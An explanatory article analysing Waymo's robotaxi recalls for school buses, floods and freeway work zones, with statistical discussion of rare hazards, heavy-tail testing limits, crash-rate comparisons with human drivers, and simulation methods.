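Suppose a fleet drives two million miles in a wet week, meets a flooded road once every 100,000 miles, and mishandles one in five. These rates are invented.

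| Remedy | Encounters a week | Failure rate per encounter | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 in 5 | 4 |
| Changed behaviour | 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| Narrower domain that avoids nine floods in ten | 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 2 | 1 in 50 | 0.04 |
| Suspension | 0 | Unknown | 0 |

Changing the software's behaviour and narrowing its domain prevent the same number of failures here, but narrowing the domain leaves the company with less evidence. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 150 encounters without a failure to show that the rate was below 1 in 50. That would take seven and a half wet weeks at 20 encounters a week, but 75 wet weeks if a narrower domain cut encounters to two a week. Doing both prevents the most failures, but the company may wait a very long time to find out whether the new software works.

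Narrowing the domain is quick. Waymo imposed its flood limits within a day, when it had no software remedy to offer. This only works if the company knows in advance where the hazard will be. It can put a planned ramp closure on the cars' maps or keep cars off a low-lying road when the forecast is bad, but it can't do the same for a blocked drain or cones that a road crew set out ten minutes ago. The limits don't change *p*, so a car that meets the hazard anyway is as likely to fail as before. If the limits had gaps, one would expect incidents like those in Atlanta and those on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its freeway operations.

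Changing the car's behaviour is the only one of these remedies that is a repair, because it covers hazards that nobody forecast. It is also the most likely to introduce the opposite error. If engineers make a car stop for any water it can't measure, it will sometimes stop for a puddle. The flood recall and the Oak Street car are examples of these opposite errors, though nobody has shown that a change by Waymo replaced one error with the other.

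Suspending the service is certain to work while it lasts, if it starts early enough. On 18 November, Waymo suspended service during the storm, after some of its cars had reached flooded streets. On 23 November, it did so before the worst of the weather. But suspension does not fix the fault, and cars that are off the road meet no hazards that engineers could learn from. Waymo has partly solved this by continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can correct the software's errors as they happen.

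Suspension also moves the risk elsewhere. A car that can't use the freeway takes longer routes on city streets, which have more pedestrians and cyclists, and a passenger whose ride Waymo cancels may drive instead. These risks don't make suspension a bad choice for a fault that could kill a road worker, but *F* omits them because it counts only the failures at one hazard.

### Repairs that may have held

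Waymo issued two earlier software recalls for simpler problems, one in 2024 over a collision with a utility pole and one in 2025 over collisions with gates and chains. When CBS News listed Waymo's recent troubles in November 2026, it mentioned no collision of either kind. That is weak evidence that the recalls fixed these problems, since a car that scrapes a gate at low speed seldom makes the news.

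There is some reason to expect such repairs to last, because a pole stands still and the car should always avoid it. Engineers can also test the repair in a simulator with poles of all sizes, without waiting for another collision. The right response to a school bus, by contrast, depends on its lights, its stop arm, the layout of the road and the state's law, and it changes while the car is waiting. Water is also harder to handle than a pole, because it may look the same at five centimetres deep as at fifty.

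The later version of the school-bus repair may also have held. In reply to the recall query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026". This statement deserves more weight than most company assurances because we can compare it with an earlier rate. From 25 September to 14 November 2025, Waymo knew of 12 citations for the original fault, or about 1.7 a week. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. At the old rate, Waymo would have received about 34 citations in that time, and its larger fleet should have received more. Chance is very unlikely to explain why it received none.

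A change in how often police or schools issue citations is a likelier explanation. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and then an official who acts on the evidence. The first event that Waymo's recall report attributes to the fault, on 22 September 2025, brought no citation. If cameras on buses recorded the cars as reliably in 2026 as in 2025, the behaviour has probably improved a great deal. The statement also suggests that citations continued until around March, about four months after the hotfix. If so, at least part of the improvement came from later changes, which Waymo has not described publicly.

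It is too early to tell whether the other November recall fixed its fault. A Waymo car had followed an officer's hand signals at a junction, something then hid the officer for a moment, and the car was involved in a collision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

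### Should the cars run while the fault is known?

In a November 2025 letter, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had done more work on the software and could "guarantee" that the cars would obey the law. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

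Nobody can give the guarantee the district asked for, about software or about a human driver. A request to pause for a few weeks during school hours is harder to dismiss. There had been five violations in the previous two weeks, and Waymo had rolled out its hotfix three days earlier. A pause would have let the company test the hotfix in cars with safety drivers before children depended on it.

Waymo argued for carrying on by pointing out that no collision had occurred and that the car could still detect and avoid people while it drove past a bus. A car that would brake for a child is less dangerous than one that would not, but the stop arm exists so that a child can cross without relying on each driver's reactions. A car that passes the bus takes that protection away even if its brakes are excellent.

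The other argument compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. In the incident of 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were other cars. If human drivers pass stopped buses more often per encounter than Waymo's cars do, replacing the cars with human drivers during school hours would put children at greater risk. That would be a strong reply to the district, but it requires the rates for both groups, and the recall report gives neither. Nineteen violations would be a rate of 1% in 1,900 encounters, but 0.01% in 190,000.

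Even with both rates, the comparison would address only part of the complaint. It would help show whether the cars make the streets safer overall, but NHTSA is asking whether the remedy removed the defect, and a remedy can fail in cars that still drive more safely than people. A company that can correct its whole fleet with one update also has less excuse for leaving a known fault in use than a city has for tolerating careless drivers.

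On freeways the argument ended differently, because the California DMV used its power to stop the cars. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company as calling the November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety. The 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn make 24 without a collision, which is only limited reassurance. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision in as many as one entry in eight. Even this limit assumes that the entries were independent, and they may not have been, because seven happened in one area on one day.

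### What the counts leave out

Waymo's fleet grew during this period. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488, or 46% more. The recalls don't all apply to the same versions of the system, so these figures give only a rough idea of the growth. A larger fleet encounters more buses, floods and cones, so the number of incidents can rise even if each encounter has become safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

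The same caution applies to the most damaging fact about the school-bus repair, that most incidents came after it. The period before the repair was only about nine weeks, from the wide release of the faulty software to the end of the repair's rollout, and the period after it may have been much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 35 weeks of school. Then 60% would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.9. If the later period was only ten weeks, 30 incidents would mean the rate had risen to 3 a week.

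NHTSA has not released the numbers that would settle this. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but keeps the total confidential. Whatever the rate was, incidents after the remedy date show that the hotfix did not completely stop the cars from passing school buses.

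For work zones, the counts before and after the repair are close. Waymo lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, a drop of about a fifth per day. If the cars drove twice as far per day on freeways in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by about 60%, and if they drove half as far, it rose by about 60%. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August, but Waymo has not published its freeway miles for either period or the number of work zones the cars passed correctly. The spring count may also be incomplete, because Waymo wrote that it restricted freeway driving in May after "these and other events".

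At the end of November 2026, NHTSA's recall query and the NTSB's investigation of the school-bus incidents were open. California's freeway order was in force, and Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. NHTSA had not found the school-bus remedy inadequate, and Waymo had not yet shown the DMV that its cars could handle a work zone.

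## How much do rare situations limit the reliability of driverless cars?

School buses, flooded roads and work zones are familiar hazards, so Waymo's engineers could at least name them before trying to fix the software. Roads also have hazards that nobody has listed. A single car will probably never encounter a particular one, but a large fleet will keep encountering some of them. How much they limit reliability depends mostly on how many there are and how much fixing the software for one helps with others.

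### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who commented on Waymo's freeway problems, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. He doubts that a company can make a car safe enough by driving it, recording its failures and fixing them one by one.

The short-tail world has 100 hazards, and a car meets each of them once per million miles on average. The long-tail world has 100,000 hazards, and a car meets each of them once per billion miles. Both worlds start with about 100 hazardous encounters per million miles, so the cars seem equally safe at first.

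Now suppose engineers repair each hazard as soon as a car meets it, and every repair works. If a hazard occurs once in *M* miles on average, the probability that no car has met it after *t* miles is *e*^(−*t*/*M*). The table shows how many times per million miles a car would still meet an unrepaired hazard.

| Miles driven so far | Short-tail world | Long-tail world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
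| 1 million | 37 | 99.9 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 99 |
| 100 million | Practically 0 | 90 |
| 1 billion | Practically 0 | 37 |

After 10 million miles, the short-tail world almost certainly has no hazards left. In the long-tail world, engineers have made about 1,000 successful repairs but removed only 1% of the risk. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used distances 100 times longer. In his long-tail case, a billion miles of testing and fixing raises the average distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

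The example doesn't show whether real driving situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" rule out this approach. He is more certain in the later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

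His main reason is that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Twenty such details, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Most of them need no special response, though, so there are far fewer hazards than combinations.

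The example also assumes that each repair removes only one hazard. If each repair also removed 99 similar hazards, the long-tail world would have 1,000 groups of hazards, and a car would meet a hazard from each group once per 10 million miles. Ten million miles of driving and fixing would remove 63% of the risk instead of 1%. The dispute is therefore largely about how well repairs generalise. KataGo's trouble with variants of the same trap suggests that retraining can generalise poorly. Koopman suspects that end-to-end driving software has the same weakness, though he calls this speculation.

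Koopman's claim is harder to test because he counts any mistake made without an equipment defect as an edge case, reasoning that the car must have lacked training for it. By that definition, edge cases cause all such mistakes, however few kinds of edge case there are. But more varied training data might not have prevented the conflict between two parts of Waymo's software that sent its cars past school buses in autumn 2025.

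### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can use its own records to estimate which world it is in. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of encounters.

For example, a fleet might record 20 unusual encounters: nine with debris, five with loose animals, three with funeral processions, and one each with a film set, a runaway trolley and a fallen balloon. Three kinds occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15%. This works because each of those three would have been new to a fleet that had recorded only the other 19 encounters, and new kinds should keep appearing at about the same rate.

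After 10 million miles, a fleet in either imaginary world has had about 1,000 encounters with hazards. In the short-tail world, nearly every hazard has appeared several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the long-tail world, about 990 of the encounters were with hazards that have appeared only once, so the estimate is 99%.

The estimate depends on how people classify encounters. For example, a dog on a lead and a horse on a motorway could count as one kind of encounter or two. Silent failures are recorded only if somebody notices them, and the estimate applies only to the roads and conditions in which the data was collected. No robotaxi company appears to publish the counts an outsider would need to calculate it.

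### Why a fleet learns so little from rare events

A related problem is that dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022; later version in *Nature Communications*, 2024), they argue that it underlies difficulties in perception, prediction, decision-making and testing.

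Suppose a network learns from a million moments of driving, ten of them dangerous. Each dangerous moment shifts a particular weight in the network by 10 units in the right direction, and each of the remaining moments shifts the same weight by 1 unit up or down at random. The dangerous moments add up to 100 units. The random shifts partly cancel out but typically leave about 1,000 units, the square root of a million, which hides the useful change. With more data, the useful part grows in proportion to the number of moments, while the random part grows only with its square root. The two become equal at 100 million moments.

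Training only on the dangerous moments would avoid most of this noise. Liu and Feng prove that if uneventful data contribute nothing on average to the quantity being estimated, setting their contribution to zero leaves the average unchanged and cannot increase the variance. But engineers first have to know which moments were dangerous. If the software failed to detect a pedestrian and the car happened not to hit them, the log may look like that of an uneventful drive.

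### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe?

In the US, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, according to *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the research institute RAND. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the death rate. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, RAND's technical report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

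Measuring an improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, and criticises such models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which is based on the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It was adding nearly 4 million a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and a passing car then hit the motorcyclist and fled. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after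 another driver's car hit him and threw him against a Waymo car (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

A fair comparison has to count these deaths against Waymo, because the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong. The national rate is still an imperfect benchmark because it covers motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in the areas where it operates.

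Its mileage also combines years of software releases and leaves out some conditions. For example, none of the five cities gets much snow. If a hazard occurs once per billion miles on average, cars driving 271.3 million miles have only a 24% chance of encountering it at least once.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are more common than deaths, so the miles driven so far provide much more evidence about them. In a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers' crashes, across 11 crash types. According to Waymo, whose researchers wrote the paper, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

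Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles. The peer review doesn't cover these newer figures, but outsiders can reproduce them from the crash reports and mileage the company publishes.

| Outcome, up to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
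| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large reduction, if the benchmark is right.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made an independent comparison. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the government, but people often don't report such bumps to the police. The researchers therefore read the account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

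Waymo cars in the study had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. There were no deaths, but at the human rate in the study's data, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over this distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

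Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging what people would report is subjective. Their result also varies by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

### How much the human benchmark matters

For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers use 1.27. Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.5 because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland.

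Waymo's choice is reasonable, since a car on crowded streets should be compared with people driving on the same streets. But the size of the reduction then depends on a model of local risk. Removing only the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%. In San Francisco, the IIHS figures still show a reduction of about 76% in injury crashes, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

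Critics also object that the average human drives an older car than Waymo's and may be drunk or distracted. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo took part, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

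Robotaxis often drive empty, which also lowers the number of injuries. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports on driverless crashes. Its results match Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most. But the mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes less often overall.

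This evidence makes a strong case that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets it serves. It doesn't extend to other companies or to freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. The comparison also leaves out events without a collision, so the school-bus violations and the 24 entries into freeway work zones would not change these figures. Koopman writes that "Getting lucky doesn't scale" and objects to treating such events as harmless.

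### Safer on average, worse in some situations

A driverless fleet can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still badly handle some situations that people handle well. The totals in the table below are Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles, but the breakdown by cause is invented.

| Cause | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 3.75 | 0.27 |
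| Odd situations | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.77 | 0.67 |

This fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes overall but 20 times as many in odd situations. This is possible because people and software tend to fail for different reasons. Many crashes on ordinary roads happen because the driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Software doesn't have these problems, but it may lack the general knowledge that helps a person handle a strange situation.

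Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the road. Something seemed wrong, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, pulling against a lead he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the lead. He had presumably never trained for this, but he knew enough about dogs to be careful.

The real division is probably less extreme than in the table. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it had almost always been too cautious.

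Excessive caution can be dangerous. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it over more than two minutes before a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A human driver who took the wrong ramp would almost certainly have driven on to the next exit.

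Averages can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn against accepting such a shift just because total risk falls. If a new system cut a city's deaths from 100 to 50 but doubled pedestrian deaths from 10 to 20, pedestrians would have good reason to object. Waymo's data show a lower risk for pedestrians, with seven injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 93. For smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a bus, there are too few crashes to tell whether risk has risen or fallen.

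### One fault in every car

If 4,000 human drivers each meet one dark traffic signal on the same day, some may misjudge it while others judge it correctly. But if one of 4,000 robotaxis with identical software misjudges a dark signal, the others are likely to make the same mistake.

If 4,000 human drivers, each at a different junction, independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking it on a given day, about four junctions will be blocked each day, and very rarely more than ten. If 4,000 robotaxis instead share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and affects all of them, the average is still four blocked junctions a day, but all 4,000 are blocked on one day and none on the other 999. A city can clear four junctions with a few police officers, but it can't clear 4,000 at once.

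A shared fault also makes a clean record less informative. If 4,000 people get through the day without trouble, that is 4,000 separate pieces of evidence, but the same result from 4,000 identical cars may amount to little more than one. Real fleets fall somewhere in between because the cars' positions and surroundings differ. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, but enough of them needed help at the same time to cause long delays.

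A software update can fix a fault across the whole fleet, but it can introduce a new one just as quickly. Companies can limit the damage by sending each release to a small part of the fleet first, although a hazard that occurs once per billion miles is unlikely to turn up during such a trial.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international safety standard from 2022, covers systems that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misinterprets the image. The standard divides driving situations into four groups, based on whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

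| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at an ordinary red light | The car drives between cones into a closed lane, and its developer knows this |
| Unknown | The car would handle an odd vehicle correctly, but nobody has tested it | The car would mishandle a combination of events that nobody has thought of |

The developer has to make both unsafe areas small enough. Testing and experience on the road turn unknown hazards into known ones, and the developer can then fix the software or keep the cars away from the hazard. A regression in a new release can make a safe situation unsafe again.

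Developers can work through a list of known unsafe situations, but nobody can list the unknown ones. Under the standard, developers therefore set their own criteria for acceptable risk and argue that the remaining risk meets them. The Good-Turing estimate can support this argument by showing how often new kinds of situation still turn up, though not how many of them the car would handle badly.

### Accelerated simulation

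Engineers can make a dangerous situation much more common in a simulator than it is on the road. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in 5% of these cases. That is one crash per 200,000 miles, so an ordinary simulation needs about a million miles to produce five crashes. If engineers make the cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent, 1,000 simulated miles will contain about 100 cut-ins and produce about five crashes. Dividing the resulting crash rate by 1,000 gives the true rate. This technique is called importance sampling.

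In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) used an adaptive version of this method to test an entire driving system in a highway scenario. The adaptive version was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation. The gain was much smaller than in the example above, where the engineers already knew which situation was dangerous.

The result can only be as accurate as the assumed frequencies, which come from a model of ordinary traffic. A simulator that doesn't include trailing dog leads will produce no accidents with them, however fast it runs. Accelerated simulation is therefore best at measuring hazards that engineers already know about, or that can arise from the behaviour they have modelled.

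### Generated scenes and reasoning

Developers are also trying to test their software on hazards that nobody has recorded. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes look and change, and can then generate new ones. Waymo has built one to simulate what its cars' sensors would detect in rare scenes. Engineers can simulate a flood on a street that has never flooded and see how the driving software responds.

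Generated scenes could help with unusual combinations of familiar things. But the generator also learns from data, so it may show water or smoke behaving as it usually does in that data rather than as it would in the actual situation. Someone also has to ask for the right scene or have a program search for it. Koopman expects generated training data to help but not to be enough. No known independent result from 2025 or 2026 measures how much generated scenes reduce failures on real roads.

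In an older simulation study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a developer's claim about its own software, and the choice of crashes favours the software. People failed in these crashes, so they would include few situations that people handle easily and software does not.

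Another approach is to have the driving model reason in language before it acts, as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) does. Given the stop sign on a pole, such a model might write that a worker is holding the sign, then conclude that the car should wait. It could apply knowledge from books and pictures to a scene missing from its driving data, much as Koopman used what he knew about dogs.

If this works, a car could handle some hazards that nobody had identified beforehand, which would weaken the heavy-tail argument more than any amount of extra mileage. But reasoning takes time, and it can't correct for an object that the cameras missed. The written reasons may also differ from whatever determines the car's path. No independent road results are known here either, so it's too early to say how much of the tail such models can cover.

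### Recognising the unfamiliar

A car doesn't have to know how to handle every hazard if it can tell that something is wrong and get help. In the long-tail world, a car that recognised 90% of hazards and recovered each time would cut dangerous encounters from 100 to 10 per million miles. Fixing hazards one by one as cars meet them would take about 2.3 billion miles to achieve the same reduction, or more than eleven years at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026.

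Koopman regards remote assistance as the industry's admission that it can't train for every edge case. He doesn't object to it, provided the car can detect when it needs help and the person helping understands the scene, has the time and means to act, and chooses correctly. He considers the first condition far from solved, because learned software tends to be overconfident in the situations its training covered least.

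Waymo replies that remote assistance has been part of its design from the start, and that an independent audit found its programme in line with the industry's best practices. An audit of practices is useful, but it can't replace data on how often the cars ask for help when they need it, which Waymo does not appear to have published.
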